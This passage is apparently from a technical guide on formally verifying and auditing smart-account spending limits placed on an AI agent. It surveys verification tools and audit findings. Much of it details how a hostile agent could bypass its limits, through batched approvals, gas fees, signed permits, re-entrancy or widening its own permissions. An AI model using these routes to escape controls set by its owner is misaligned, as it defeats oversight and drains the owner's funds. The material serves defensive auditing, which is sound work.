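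S′ and L′ are the values of S and L after a call. For `setLimit`, the constraints are S ≤ L, S′ = S, L′ = newL and S′ > L′. The values L = 100, S = 80 and newL = 50 satisfy all four, so they are a counterexample. A solver might equally return L = 1, S = 1 and newL = 0. For a payment in the same window, the constraints include S + a ≤ L, S′ = S + a, L′ = L and S′ > L′. No numbers satisfy all four, which proves that a payment on this path keeps to the limit. A payment in a new window follows a second path, which first sets S to zero.

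The number of paths can grow quickly. Green notes in *Solana formal verification* that ten branches in a row can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths and that a loop can produce infinitely many. Tools differ in how they handle this growth and in whether they consider one call, a fixed sequence of calls, or any sequence.

The Certora Prover takes a separate file of rules and invariants. A rule describes one situation, such as what a transfer does to two balances. The Prover checks an invariant by the induction above, covering the starting case and every function that can change the contract's state. Ghost variables get their values through hooks, which are pieces of specification code that run whenever the contract reads or writes a given storage entry. A RareSkills walk-through of a specification for ERC-721 tokens, which are each unique, uses one ghost to count the tokens that have an owner and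 another to add up everyone's balances. The invariant is that the two totals are equal. For a spending limit, a hook on the token's balance table could add to G whenever the account's balance falls.

RareSkills also explains two kinds of false alarm. If a ghost has no stated starting value, the Prover assumes that it may start at any number, and could report a violation with G at 500 before the first payment. If the contract calls code that the Prover doesn't have, the Prover assumes that the call may change ghosts and storage arbitrarily. Line 8 is such a call until the verifier includes the token contract. Supplying the missing facts prevents these false alarms, but a fact assumed without proof can hide a real bug. RareSkills's first rule for transfers assumes that two balances never add up to more than the largest number the contract can store, which also stops the Prover from testing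 for overflow. The later version replaces this assumption with an invariant that the Prover has checked.

Halmos and Kontrol start from ordinary tests but treat the payment amounts as unknowns. An ordinary test might pay 40 tokens and then 60, while a symbolic test covers every pair of amounts. A symbolic test with three payments can still miss a fault that needs a fourth. The developer can avoid this by starting from an arbitrary state in which the invariant holds and making a single arbitrary call, which turns the test into one step of the induction. Neither tool needs a special language for ghosts, because the test contract can keep its own total of the tokens that have left. Kontrol runs its tests on a mathematical definition of the Ethereum Virtual Machine, the part of Ethereum that executes contracts, and lets the user supply lemmas where the automatic search gets stuck.

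SMTChecker, which comes with the Solidity compiler, treats each `require` as an assumption and tries to prove each `assert`. One of its two engines examines each function separately. The other models the contract's lifetime as a loop in which somebody may call any public function at each iteration, and tries to find an invariant of that loop automatically. To check G ≤ S, a developer would add G to a copy of the contract as an ordinary variable and assert the inequality after each payment.

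| Tool | What the developer writes | Result if the search succeeds | Result if it finds a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certora Prover | Rules, invariants and ghosts in a separate file | "Verified" for a rule, or for an invariant and each function | Values and a trace of the calls |
| Halmos | Tests with unknown inputs | A pass for all the paths explored | Inputs that make the test fail |
| Kontrol | The same kind of test, with lemmas where needed | A completed proof | The path that failed and its conditions |
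| SMTChecker | `assert` statements in the contract | The `assert` counts as proved | A warning, usually with values and the calls that lead there |
| Kani | Test harnesses in the Rust language | "Successful" within the loop bounds | "Failed", with example values on request |

All of them can also run out of time or give up. That result is not evidence for or against the property, so a reviewer should count it as unproved.

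### Squads, and a verification without spending limits

A well-known case study used Kani, a verification tool for Rust code, on Squads, a multisig wallet on the Solana blockchain. A multisig wallet needs votes from several members before it pays. Squads now also has spending limits. OtterSec (2023), a security firm, published the case study by Green in January of that year.

Green used bounded model checking, which follows every path through a program up to a set number of loop repetitions and passes the resulting constraints to a solver. His tool generated harnesses from invariants that the developer attached to an account. Each harness assumes the invariant holds, runs one instruction, and checks that the instruction either fails or leaves the invariant true. A program that rejected every instruction would pass these checks, so Green added separate checks that instructions succeed when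 they should.

His first example shows how counterexamples help in writing a specification. He began with the claim that creating a multisig always succeeds. The solver found a counterexample with a threshold of 33,764 votes and only 19 members. He required the threshold to be no higher than the number of members, and the next counterexample had a threshold of zero. He excluded that, and the third had 536,870,920 members. Once he capped the membership at 65,535, the check succeeded in under seven seconds.

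Another counterexample was a false alarm of a kind that anyone verifying a spending limit is likely to meet. Green claimed that removing a member fails if the multisig has one member or none. The solver found a multisig with no members, from which the removal succeeded without doing anything. No such multisig can exist, because creation requires at least one member and every instruction preserves that condition. Adding this condition as an invariant excluded the case. Similarly, a solver that checks `pay` on its own may start from a state with G = 90 and S = 10. The remedy is to prove G ≤ S as an invariant of all functions together, so that each check can assume it at the start.

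Green could not verify what happens when the multisig calls another program, since that program's code could do anything. He suggests checking the invariant again at runtime, after the call returns, and cancelling the transaction if the check fails. A post-condition on an account's balance enforces a spending limit in the same way.

The properties in Green's study cover creating a multisig, the voting threshold and removing members, but not spending limits. Squads Labs, the company behind the wallet, says that version 3 was the first formally verified program on Solana and that version 4 introduced spending limits. Squads' *Formal Verifications* now lists version 4 as verified by two independent auditors, and Squads Labs' *Formal Verification and Security Analysis Report of v4 by Certora* announces one of the two results. An owner relying on these verifications for an agent's limit should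 check the reports for a property that ties the amount leaving the wallet to the amount the contract counts, because "formally verified" on a product page could refer to the voting threshold alone.

### The Tezos Spending Limit Contract

Nomadic Labs' *Formally Verifying a Critical Smart Contract* (2020) describes a proof about the spending limit in a contract for Cortez, a phone wallet on the Tezos blockchain. The company wanted to limit what a thief could take with a stolen phone, which is similar to limiting losses when an agent's key is stolen or misused.

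The contract has two roles. The user, who corresponds to the agent, can send payments up to the limit. The administrator, who corresponds to the owner, can replace all the contract's stored data, including both keys, or supply a function whose payments the contract makes without applying the limit. In an earlier version the administrator could only replace the data, so a payment above the limit took three calls: one to raise the limit, one to pay and one to restore the limit. The contract recognises both roles by their signatures, regardless of who submits the call.

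The limit applies to a rolling window. The contract keeps a queue of recent payments and the amount the user may still spend. When the user submits a list of payments, the contract removes expired entries from the queue, adds their amounts back to the remaining amount, and subtracts the total of the new list. Because it counts the list as a whole, splitting a payment does not let the user spend more. Amounts of tez, the Tezos currency, cannot be negative, so the whole call fails if the subtraction would go below zero. This enforces the limit without an explicit comparison.

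Nomadic Labs gives an example with a limit of 30 tez per 40 minutes. The user sends 3 tez at 12:20 and 10 at 12:40, which leaves 17. At 13:10 the user tries to send 30. The first payment has expired, but only 20 tez are available, so the contract rejects the call without changing anything. At 13:20 the user asks to send 15, and the contract pays.

To save gas, the developers stored the queue as two lists. The contract adds new payments to the front of one list and takes the oldest payments from the front of the other. When the second list is empty, the contract reverses the first and moves it across. This avoids searching to the end of a single list each time, but it makes the code harder to compare with the simple idea of a queue, which was one of Nomadic Labs' reasons for attempting a proof.

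### What the Coq theorem establishes

Nomadic Labs wrote the proof in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof people write with some automated help. Mi-Cho-Coq, a Coq library, defines what every instruction does in Michelson, the low-level language in which Tezos runs contracts. The developers wrote this contract in Michelson by hand.

The library works backwards from a desired result to the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on the input that guarantees that result. In the ten-line contract, the desired result of line 7 is S ≤ L. The weakest precondition is S + a ≤ L, which is the condition line 6 checks. *Making Tezos smart contracts more reliable with Coq* (Bernardo, Cauderlier and colleagues, 2021) describes a proof that the library's calculation is correct, so a user doesn't have to trust it separately.

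According to the main theorem, given enough steps, the contract turns an input into a particular output if and only if the specification allows that pair. The contract therefore never does anything the specification forbids and never rejects a payment it permits. An invariant such as S ≤ L can't guarantee the second property, because a contract that rejected every call would also satisfy S ≤ L.

The theorem also covers payments, without needing a ghost variable. A Michelson contract returns its new stored data and a list of operations, including any payments, which Tezos carries out after the contract has run. The specification can therefore require in a single statement that the payments on the list are the ones that the user ordered and the queue recorded.

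The work took about three weeks and 1,377 lines of Coq. The queue, a gas-saving way of storing a list, accounts for 518 of those lines, and another 269 are general lemmas that Nomadic Labs hoped to reuse. That leaves about 590 for everything else, so the queue took nearly as much work as the rest of the contract. This suggests that a developer who intends to prove a spending limit should first ask whether a simpler counter would do.

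### From one call to many

The theorem concerns one call at a time. Nomadic Labs described this as half of the puzzle, and its example of the missing half was a proof that the funds in the contract can eventually be used. *Formal verification of smart contracts* calls this a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens, whereas a safety property states that nothing bad ever happens.

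The limit also applies across many calls, since "at most 30 tez in any 40 minutes" may involve a dozen payments, but it can be proved by hand with a short argument. Let R be the remaining amount and Q the sum of the payments in the queue. At the start, R is 30 and Q is zero. Removing an expired payment moves its amount from Q to R, and a new payment moves its amount from R to Q, so R + Q is always 30. R can't be negative, so Q is at most 30. Every payment from the last 40 minutes is still in the queue, so these payments total at most 30 tez. Coq hasn't checked this argument, but it needs only the single-call behaviour that Nomadic Labs proved and the assumption that the administrator doesn't change the stored data.

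That assumption matters because the contract stores no separate limit; the limit is the sum of R and Q. Suppose 13 tez are in the queue and the administrator, wanting a limit of 20, sets the remaining amount to 20 instead of 7. R + Q is now 33, which permanently becomes the new limit. Setting a limit of 10 is harder because R would have to be −3. The administrator would have to set R to zero and cut the record of past payments to 10. The owner who lowers L from 100 to 50 while S is 80 faces the same problem, but this contract has nowhere to store the new limit.

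Liveness is harder to prove. After 40 quiet minutes, the next call should clear the queue and restore the full 30 tez. But a hostile user could fill the queue with thousands of tiny payments, and clearing them all could use more gas than one call is allowed. The theorem's "enough steps" condition is there so that Coq accepts the definition, and is unrelated to gas. In 2021, Bernardo and colleagues listed a gas model as future work, along with calls to other contracts and reasoning about a contract's whole lifetime. They mention two other systems, ConCert and Scilla, that already handled lifetimes.

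No published proof about sequences of calls to this contract seems to have followed. Nomadic Labs' *Introducing Mi-Cho-Coq v1.0* (2021) lists the spending limit among the contracts the company had verified, along with token contracts and versions of the Dexter exchange. The library's open code changes on GitLab, the latest from April 2023, deal mostly with tokens, exchanges and improvements to the library itself.

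### The printed pseudocode and the proved code

For readability, Nomadic Labs printed the contract as pseudocode in CameLIGO, a higher-level language for Tezos. If deployed, this pseudocode would not limit spending over time. It stores each payment with its time, and at the next call it removes every entry whose stored time is not in the future. It copies the window length from the old stored data to the new but never uses it. A payment of 30 tez at 12:00 therefore expires at the next call, even one in the same second, and the user can immediately send 30 more. The 30 tez limit applies only to each call, and the user can make as many calls as the balance allows.

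The fix is to store the payment's expiry time, as the Michelson code in Nomadic Labs' *Cortez security by using the Spending Limit contract* (2019) does. The code adds the window length to the current time, stores the result, and releases the amount once that time arrives. This was an earlier version, for a test network, and Nomadic Labs had verified only part of it at the time.

The pseudocode has a second fault, which is that its signatures don't cover every part of a call. Each payment call names the key that will sign for the user next time, but the signature covers only the payments and a number that prevents replays. Because anyone may submit a signed call, an outsider who saw a pending one could substitute their own key and then sign as the user. The pseudocode for the administrator's function has the same gap, which would give the outsider control of the whole contract. In the 2019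 Michelson code, the user's signature also covers the next key.

The theorem is about a particular Michelson script, so neither fault counts against it, and flawless pseudocode would not have been evidence for it. Anyone relying on the proof has to read the specification used in Coq and compare the proved script with the one on the blockchain. The specification needs as much care as the code, because if it had also left out the window length, Coq would have accepted a proof that the faulty contract met it.

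The specification needs to define whether a payment still counts against the limit when it is exactly as old as the time window. In the worked example, the payment of 10 tez from 12:40 is exactly 40 minutes old at 13:20. Nomadic Labs still counts it, so 20 tez are available and 5 remain after the payment of 15. The 2019 code would release the 10 tez at 13:20, so 30 would be available and 15 would remain.

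The same caution applies on Ethereum, where developers usually write in Solidity or Vyper and a compiler produces the bytecode that runs. In *Isabelle/EVM*, a paper in the proceedings *7th International Workshop on Formal Methods for Blockchains* (Bartoletti and Marmsoler, 2026), Card and Marmsoler describe a 2023 bug in the Vyper compiler. The source code correctly included a lock against re-entrant calls, in which a contract receives a second call before it has finished the first, but the compiled code had no working lock, and thieves took 52 million dollars. A proof about the source code would not have revealed the bug. Card and Marmsoler define all current Ethereum instructions, including calls between contracts, in the proof assistant Isabelle, and they tested the definition on 25,000 cases from Ethereum's official test suite. With a definition like this, one can state and prove G ≤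 S for the compiled account and the compiled token together.

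## Finding every path by which money can leave

Money can leave a smart account by many more paths than it can leave the ten-line contract. The spending limit holds only if, for each path, the account either adds the amount spent to the counter or blocks the agent from using the path. Auditors have repeatedly found counters that added correctly but missed a path.

### An inventory of exits

A reviewer should start from the assets the account holds, because a list of payment functions omits anything its author didn't think of as a payment. Ether leaves when a call sends it or when the account pays for gas. Tokens leave when the token's own contract lowers the account's balance, so the reviewer has to find every function in that contract that can lower it. For each exit, the reviewer then records either the line of code that counts the amount against the limit or the rule that blocks the agent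 from using that exit, and reports a flaw if there is neither.

The data-buying agent may only make USDC payments, so most of its entries are prohibitions.

| How value can leave | What the account's code can check | Entry for the data-buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ether sent with a call | The amount attached to the call | Reject any amount above zero |
| Token transfer | The recipient and the amount | Charge the full amount before making the call |
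| Approval and later withdrawal | The approved amount when the agent grants it, and nothing at withdrawal | Reject `approve` and similar functions |
| Signed permit | Nothing when the agent signs, and only the signature when someone uses the permit | Reject the agent's signature |
| Gas | The fee terms, during validation | Require a specified paymaster |
| Call into another contract | The call, but not what the other contract does next | Allow calls to the USDC contract only |
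| Delegatecall, or a call to the account itself | The call | Reject both |

If an account allows approvals, it has to count them against the spending limit when the agent grants them, because none of the account's code runs when the approved party withdraws the money.

Calls into other contracts are the hardest to account for. Suppose the owner once approved an exchange to withdraw 500 USDC, and the agent is allowed to call that exchange. The agent can sell the 500 USDC and have the exchange send the proceeds to an accomplice. The agent never calls `transfer` or `approve`, so a counter that tracks only those functions records nothing.

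Some calls also look like ordinary payments but mean something else. ERC-721 tokens have an `approve` function with the same name and layout as the ERC-20 one, but its number identifies an item. A counter that reads this number as an amount would count item 7 as seven units of spending, whatever the item is worth. *Coinbase Spend Permissions ERC-6492 Audit*, from Cantina, a company that organises security reviews, lists ERC-721 handling among the edge cases in Coinbase's contract and mentions inconsistent encodings for ether. Contracts often represent ether by a placeholder address, and if one contract accepted two placeholders, a reviewer would have to check that both share a counter.

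A verification tool can help find paths missing from the inventory. The hook on the token's balance table adds every decrease in the account's balance to G, whichever function causes it. If the model allows the agent to make any call its key permits and an accomplice to call the token contract at any time, a counterexample to G ≤ S will contain the missing path.

### Rejecting calls the counter cannot read

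*Metamask Delegation Framework April 2025* (Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze, 2025) audits a MetaMask contract that blocks most of these paths in a few lines of code. The contract is an enforcer, MetaMask's term for a contract that checks one condition on a delegated permission. It applies a periodic limit to ether and to each of several tokens. In simplified form, it handles each call as follows.

```
if the call data is 68 bytes long:
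    require ether == 0
    require function == transfer
    charge the amount to that token's limit
else if the call data is empty:
    require ether > 0
    charge the ether to the ether limit
else:
    reject
```

The final `reject` means that the developers did not have to predict every dangerous call. The two conditions on token calls are also necessary. A call to `transfer` has 4 bytes for the function, 32 for the recipient and 32 for the amount. A call to `approve` has the same length, so it passes the length test and only the function test stops it. The zero-ether test prevents a token call from carrying uncounted ether. The enforcer also refuses batches, so it does not have to account for how one call affects the next.

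MetaMask's older enforcer for ether lacks these tests, as Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze pointed out. It reads only the amount of ether attached to the call. If an owner uses it as the only condition, an agent can call the USDC contract with no ether attached and approve an accomplice to spend the whole USDC balance, and nothing counts against the limit. This stays within the ether limit but violates the fifth property in the data-buying specification, which forbids approvals and any loss of other assets. MetaMask replied that owners can add further conditions on the call data, which leaves owners to list the ways money can leave.

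The newer enforcer has no expiry date either. MetaMask said this was intentional, because owners can add a separate time condition. Without one, a limit of 100 USDC a day allows 36,500 USDC a year.

### A maximum for each payment but not for the total

Biconomy's session-key module for ERC-20 tokens stored a `maxAmount` for each key. According to Zellic's *Session key maxAmount parameter is not stateful*, a key with a `maxAmount` of 100 should have stopped working after transferring 100 tokens. The code compared each payment with 100 but did not track the total sent, so an agent could send 100 tokens repeatedly until the key expired or the account was empty.

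In the earlier notation, the code enforced aᵢ ≤ M, but the owner needed a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ B. A proof of the per-payment property would have succeeded. The lifetime property fails after two payments, such as 100 and 1, so even an ordinary test of that sequence would have revealed the mistake.

Zellic, a security firm, recommended storing the amount already transferred and checking it during validation. The code must then update that total during validation too. Biconomy implemented a fix. The code was not yet on Ethereum's main network when Zellic reviewed it, according to the firm's *Assessment Results*.

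Zellic gave the finding a medium rating overall. It considered the severity critical but the likelihood low, because owners are meant to give session keys to trusted parties. That reasoning doesn't apply when the owner treats the agent as an adversary. Anyone relying on older audits for an agent's account should recheck findings that auditors downgraded for this reason.

### Approvals in a batch

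*Alchemy Modular Account*, by Belenkov, Wang and colleagues, describes a subtler mistake in a module that did keep a total. They audited Alchemy's smart account for the security firm Quantstamp between 20 November and 19 December 2023. The mistake, MSCA-1, was one of two findings rated high. It let the holder of a session key take the account's entire balance of any token for which the key had a spending limit.

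The module inspected every call in a batch before the account made any of them. It charged a transfer in full. For an approval, it read the existing approval from the token contract and charged only the increase. If a seller already had an approval of 6 USDC and the agent raised it to 10, the module charged 4. This works when the agent makes one call at a time, but in a batch an earlier call can use up the existing approval after the module has read it.

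Suppose the limit is 10 USDC and the agent can use a contract whose `drain` function withdraws whatever the account has approved. The agent first approves that contract for 10 USDC, then repeatedly submits a batch that calls `drain` and approves another 10.

| Operation | Approval the module reads | Charge | Counter S | USDC taken so far, G | Unused approval, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
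| 2. `drain`, then approve 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3. `drain`, then approve 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| n. `drain`, then approve 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 | 10(n − 1) | 10 |

After 101 operations, the accomplice has 1,000 USDC and the counter still shows 10. The agent could also put all the pairs of calls into one batch, since the module would read the same existing approval for each.

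The attack works even if the key may call only the USDC contract. The agent can approve the account as a spender of its own USDC, then alternate between calling `transferFrom`, which uses the approval, and approving again. Blocking `transferFrom` is not enough either, because the agent may use a permitted contract, such as the accomplice, to make the withdrawal.

The invariant S ≤ L holds throughout. G ≤ S fails at the third operation, when 20 USDC have left and S is 10. For a limit that never resets, G + A ≤ S is a better property, because the owner has already lost control of money that the agent has approved. This property fails one operation earlier, when G + A = 20. To find either violation, a tool has to consider batches and include the token contract. The module's developers had 360 tests for the whole account, but Belenkov and colleagues concluded that this part needed more sophisticated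 tests.

### Charging every approval in full

Belenkov and colleagues suggested three fixes. The account could accept only `increaseAllowance` and `decreaseAllowance`, which state the change directly, but these are not part of the ERC-20 standard and some tokens lack them. It could restrict keys with a token limit to `transfer` and `approve` by default, and its documentation could describe the risk of permitting anything else. Or it could charge every approval in full, regardless of the existing approval.

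Alchemy chose to charge in full. The first operation in the table still adds 10 to the counter, but the second would raise it to 20, so the module rejects it. The amount is in the call itself, so nothing that happens earlier in the batch can change the charge. G + A ≤ S then follows by induction, because a transfer raises G and S equally, an approval of X raises A by at most X and S by exactly X, and a withdrawal moves money from A to G.

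This can use up more of an honest user's limit than the amount at risk. Suppose an agent with a limit of 10 USDC approves an exchange for 6 and then lowers the approval to 4. The module counts 6 + 4 = 10 against the limit, so the agent can spend nothing more, although at most 6 USDC could have left. Renewing an approval has a similar effect. If a seller has withdrawn 3 of an approved 10, restoring the approval to 10 uses another 10 of the limit. Cancelling an approval sets it to zero, which uses none of the limit but doesn't restore any either. The auditors asked Alchemy to warn users that careless approvals can exhaust a limit without putting more funds at risk.

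The fix is also incomplete if the limit resets. With a limit of 10 USDC a month, a hostile agent can approve a different accomplice for 10 USDC each month for a year. If none of them withdraws until December, all twelve can then take a total of 120 USDC within a minute. The property "at most 10 USDC leaves in a month" is therefore false, even though the module never charged more than 10 USDC against the limit in any month. Revoking the agent's key in December would not stop the withdrawals, because the approvals are stored in the USDC contract and the owner has to cancel each one there. Forbidding approvals is simpler for an agent that only makes payments.

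### Code that runs between the count and the payment

Alchemy's account lets several modules run code before the same operation. Finding MSCA-7 shows how another module could interfere with the count even without a batch. The agent submits a single call that approves a spender for 100 USDC, and the spender already has an approval for 100. The spending-limit module counts this as zero. A second module then runs and causes the spender to withdraw the first 100. When the account makes the agent's call, it approves the spender for another 100. The counter has not moved even though 100 USDC has left the account, and the agent can repeat the process.

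Alchemy pointed out that charging approvals in full also fixes this. The remaining risk is to modules that read something else from the chain, such as a balance, and assume it won't change before the payment. Alchemy agreed to warn developers about this. A proof of the spending-limit module alone would not cover such cases, so the model needs a second module that can do anything the account permits. The security firm Consensys Diligence (2024) found a related problem in MetaMask's system, where an enforcer for ether payments could change the final state in a way that contradicted the other enforcers. MetaMask fixed it.

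A post-condition on the account's balance would catch the withdrawal in MSCA-7 if the account recorded the balance before any module ran and checked it again after they had all finished. But an approval doesn't change the balance, and the withdrawal it allows may happen later, in a transaction where the post-condition never runs, so the check has to cover approvals too. In another audit of MetaMask's system, Consensys Diligence (2024) advised users to be especially careful if they rely on balance changes alone.

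A payment in ether to a contract also runs the recipient's code in the middle of the payment, which a USDC transfer doesn't do. Suppose the ten-line contract paid in ether, updated S only after paying, and had a contract as its agent. The agent requests 100 and, on receiving it, requests 100 again. S is still zero, so the second request passes. Ten nested requests take 1,000 before the ten-line contract first updates S.

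The final value of S depends on how the code updates it. If each update adds 100 to the current value, S ends at 1,000 and exceeds its limit. If the code saves the old value of zero before paying and writes back 0 + 100 afterwards, S ends at 100 and looks correct, so only the check G ≤ S detects the theft. Lines 7 and 8 of the original contract are in the safe order because S already includes the payment when any outside code runs. A lock against re-entrant calls gives further protection.

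Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze found a possible opening of this kind in MetaMask's adapter for token swaps. The adapter can return surplus ether to the recipient before making the swap, and the recipient could then start another swap while the tokens for the first are still in the adapter. They found no major attack but suggested adding a lock. MetaMask saw little risk, because the call would come from the account whose owner granted the permission.

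### Counters that charge too much

Checking that G ≤ S cannot reveal a counter that rises too fast. In finding MSCA-8, two other modules could each attach Alchemy's spending-limit check to the same operation, and the account would then run it twice. A payment of 4 USDC would use up 8 USDC of the agent's limit. Alchemy changed the account to run the check once and pass its result to every module that needed it.

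MetaMask's newer enforcer can reduce an agent's remaining limit when no tokens have moved, because the account ignores a token that returns `false` for a failed transfer. Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze rated this as major, and MetaMask responded by adding a warning to its documentation. Both mistakes are harmless to an owner who wants to know the maximum loss, but they matter to an agent that needs to pay a bill. Checking that S rises by exactly the amount that leaves catches both.

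Tokens that charge a fee on each transfer need more care. Cantina's March 2026 review, *Coinbase*, examined a router that withdraws tokens under a Coinbase spend permission and forwards them to a recipient the user has chosen. The reviewers tested a token with a 1 per cent fee. When the router withdraws 100 tokens, it receives 99. It then tries to forward 100 and fails, which cancels the whole transaction. If the router happens to hold one spare token, the payment succeeds, but the recipient gets 99 and the fee collector gets 2, one from each transfer.

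In both cases the counter matches what the owner's account loses, which is either nothing or the 100 tokens charged. Only a fee on top of the transfer would break G ≤ S. Coinbase documented that the router does not support tokens with transfer fees, and MetaMask said the same of tokens that deliver less than the amount sent.

Rounding can also break an exact property. The staked-ether token stETH stores ownership as shares and converts them to balances, so each transfer may be off by 1 or 2 wei. The router makes two transfers, so the recipient can receive up to 4 wei less than the amount charged. A specification for such a token should state a tolerance, and the reviewer should check that repeated rounding cannot add up to a meaningful loss.

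### Gas as a payment

A hostile agent that acts as its own bundler collects the gas fees it signs for. The EntryPoint calculates the fee from several fields in the operation. Trail of Bits singles out `preVerificationGas`, which directly reimburses the bundler for fixed costs such as submitting the operation's data. If the agent sets it to one million units and both price fields to 1,000 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), this part of the fee is one ether.

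A signature over `userOpHash`, a fingerprint of the operation that includes these fields, stops an outsider from raising them. The agent can still raise them, so the account also needs a gas limit.

An account that keeps a running gas total must increase it during validation. Suppose the account updates the total during execution instead, and the agent signs a payment of 1,000 USDC that the token limit will reject. Validation succeeds, which commits the account to the gas fee. Execution then fails and undoes all its changes, including the update to the gas total. The agent can repeat this until the ether is gone, while the USDC counter correctly shows that no USDC has left.

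This conflicts with Trail of Bits's advice to write nothing during validation. The reason for that advice is that a later operation could overwrite a stored value, but this is not a danger for a total that each operation only increases. The property must also cover failed operations by stating that the ether spent on the agent's gas never exceeds the gas limit, whether or not execution succeeds. A verifier who assumes that a failed call changes nothing, as in the proof for the ten-line contract, would miss the ether spent on gas when a call fails.

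Alchemy counts the maximum possible fee, which is the total gas limit multiplied by the maximum gas price, against an agent's gas budget because the actual cost is unknown at validation. If the budget is 0.01 ether and each operation could cost up to 0.001 ether, the agent can perform ten operations, even if each actually costs 0.0004 ether and the budget would have covered 25.

By default, Alchemy sets the ether limit to zero but doesn't cap tokens or gas. One of its code samples gives a key access to every address for an hour and caps its ether spending at 1,000,000 wei, a trillionth of an ether. The sample sets no token limit, gas limit or paymaster. An agent with this key could transfer all the account's USDC, and Alchemy warns that a compromised key without a gas rule could drain the account's ether. Belenkov and colleagues had reported in finding MSCA-33 that a limit must be set explicitly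 for each callable token, and Alchemy acknowledged the finding.

Requiring a particular paymaster protects the account but moves the cost to whoever funds the paymaster. If the owner funds one paymaster for several agents, that paymaster needs its own limits. Trail of Bits describes paymasters that pay from a shared pool during validation and try to collect from the user after execution. If the user withdraws their deposit during execution, the collection fails after the pool's money has already been spent. The fix is to take the money from each user's own deposit during validation.

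In Coinbase's spend permissions, the agent calls the manager contract from its own address, outside the EntryPoint, so no paymaster can take the owner's tokens for gas. The manager also offers no way to make arbitrary calls from the owner's account, which rules out another path for money to leave.

### Signatures that release money

A permit is a signed message that grants an approval or authorises a withdrawal. Anyone the signer gives it to can submit it later, without a transaction from the signer's account. A smart account has no private key of its own, so the contract that receives the permit calls the account's `isValidSignature` function to check the signature. If that function accepts signatures from the agent's session key, the agent can sign a permit that lets someone else take the account's tokens without the spending counter recording the transfer.

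The account can't count a permit against the spending limit when it checks the signature, because ERC-1271, the standard for these checks, makes `isValidSignature` a read-only function that cannot update a total. The function therefore has to reject signatures from the agent's key, at least for messages that can move money. The property to prove is that `isValidSignature` never accepts a signature made only by the agent's key.

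If an owner allows permits, the reviewer should count each one at its maximum amount. In Coinbase's x402 payment system, a user can sign a permit for a maximum amount, and a party called a facilitator later chooses how much to collect. Cantina's *Coinbase x402* points out that the signature does not cover the chosen amount. Trail of Bits warns that a signature may work on the owner's other accounts or on other chains unless it is tied to one account and one chain. If it isn't, an owner with three accounts who signs a permit for 100 tokens could lose 300.

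The most serious flaws in Coinbase's spend permissions were in the code that checked signatures. Cantina's *Coinbase Spend Permissions Contract Audit* reports two critical flaws through which malicious inputs could drain smart accounts. Both involved ERC-6492, a standard for checking signatures from smart accounts that do not exist yet. Before checking a signature, the contract may have to make a call that creates or prepares the account, and whoever submits the signature supplies that call. *Part 2*, by the pseudonymous author Zoldyck, explains that an attacker could use this call to make the account transfer its funds.

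A proof about the `spend` function would have succeeded, because the money left through the function that registers permissions, without involving the counter for ordinary payments. A tool would have caught the flaws by checking that `spend` is the manager's only function that can lower an account's balance, as long as it treated the supplied call as arbitrary. Coinbase fixed both flaws. A separate contract, `PublicERC6492Validator`, now checks these signatures, and accounts add only the manager as an owner.

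Coinbase then held a public audit competition from 30 October to 6 November 2024, with a prize pool of up to 75,000 dollars. Participants made 395 submissions, and Cantina's *Coinbase Spend Permissions Competition Audit* lists 17 accepted findings, all rated low or informational. This is good evidence that the manager has no obvious ways left for money to leave, but only in the version they examined. *Rhinestone* (Holterhus, Blockdev and Farkya, 2024) reports an October review of the core of Smart Sessions, a session-key system from the company Rhinestone. There seems to be no later public audit of its spending limits, so an owner who uses a newer version should repeat the inventory for the code that the account runs.

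## Reviewing whether the agent can change its limit or widen its permissions

A complete list of the ways funds can leave bounds the agent's spending only while the agent has just the permissions the owner gave it. If the agent can raise its cap from 100 USDC to 100,000, the owner can lose the larger amount even though every proof about the counter remains correct. To rule this out, a reviewer lists everything that determines the limit, finds out who can change each item, and checks whether any sequence of calls lets the agent make one of those changes.

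### Values, writers and callers

Several other values are as important to list as the caps. For example, many smart accounts are proxies. A proxy holds the money and data but runs the code of a second contract, called the implementation, whose address it stores. Anyone who can change that address can replace the spending-limit code.

For each value, the reviewer records every function that writes it and every caller those functions accept. The following table shows what the reviewer might record for the data-buying agent if its account is built from typical parts.

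| Value that determines the bound | Functions that write it | Callers they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Caps and expiry | `setCaps`, `setExpiry` | The account itself |
| Running totals | The payment function | The agent's key, through the EntryPoint |
| The agent's key | `registerKey`, `revokeKey` | The account itself; for `revokeKey`, also the agent's key |
| Allowlist of contracts the agent may call | `setAllowlist` | The account itself |
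| Required paymaster | `setPaymaster` | The account itself |
| Module list | `installModule`, `uninstallModule` | The account itself |
| Owner's key | `setOwner` | The account itself |
| Implementation address | `upgradeToAndCall` | The account itself |

The specification reserved most of these changes for the owner, but the table lists "the account itself". When the owner signs an operation, the EntryPoint calls the account, and the account then calls its own `setCaps`. The caller of `setCaps` is therefore the account, regardless of who signed the operation. This arrangement is common, and it is safe as long as only the owner can make the account call itself.

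The review is meant to find functions that can loosen the spending limit. The agent can call two of the functions that write to the relevant state. `revokeKey` can only reduce the agent's permissions. The payment function raises the running totals and resets the window total only when a new window begins. The proof about the counter covers this behavior.

### Following the agent's calls

With the table complete, the reviewer works outwards from what the agent can do at the start.

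1. Put into a set every call that the agent's key permits, and every call that anyone may make from any address, since the agent can create addresses and have accomplices.
2. For each call in the set, add the calls it causes other contracts to make, and note which contract is the caller.
3. For each call in the set that changes a permission, add whatever the new permission allows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass adds nothing.
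5. Fail the review if the set contains a function that can loosen the bound.

The procedure always stops because the reviewer records only the caller, the contract and the function, and there are finitely many combinations when all the contracts the agent might deploy count as one party. The reviewer treats arguments as arbitrary, which can cause false alarms. For example, a function that can only lower the cap would still be listed as able to change the cap, and the reviewer would have to read its conditions to clear it. Treating arguments as arbitrary can't hide a route, so if the review misses one, the table was incomplete.

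### An allowlist that includes the account

Suppose that in another version of the account, only the account itself can call `revokeKey`. The owner still wants the agent to be able to revoke its own key, so the owner adds the account's address to the agent's allowlist, alongside the USDC contract. The agent calls contracts through `agentExecute`, which checks the target contract against the allowlist but doesn't check which function is being called.

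| Pass | Calls added to the set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
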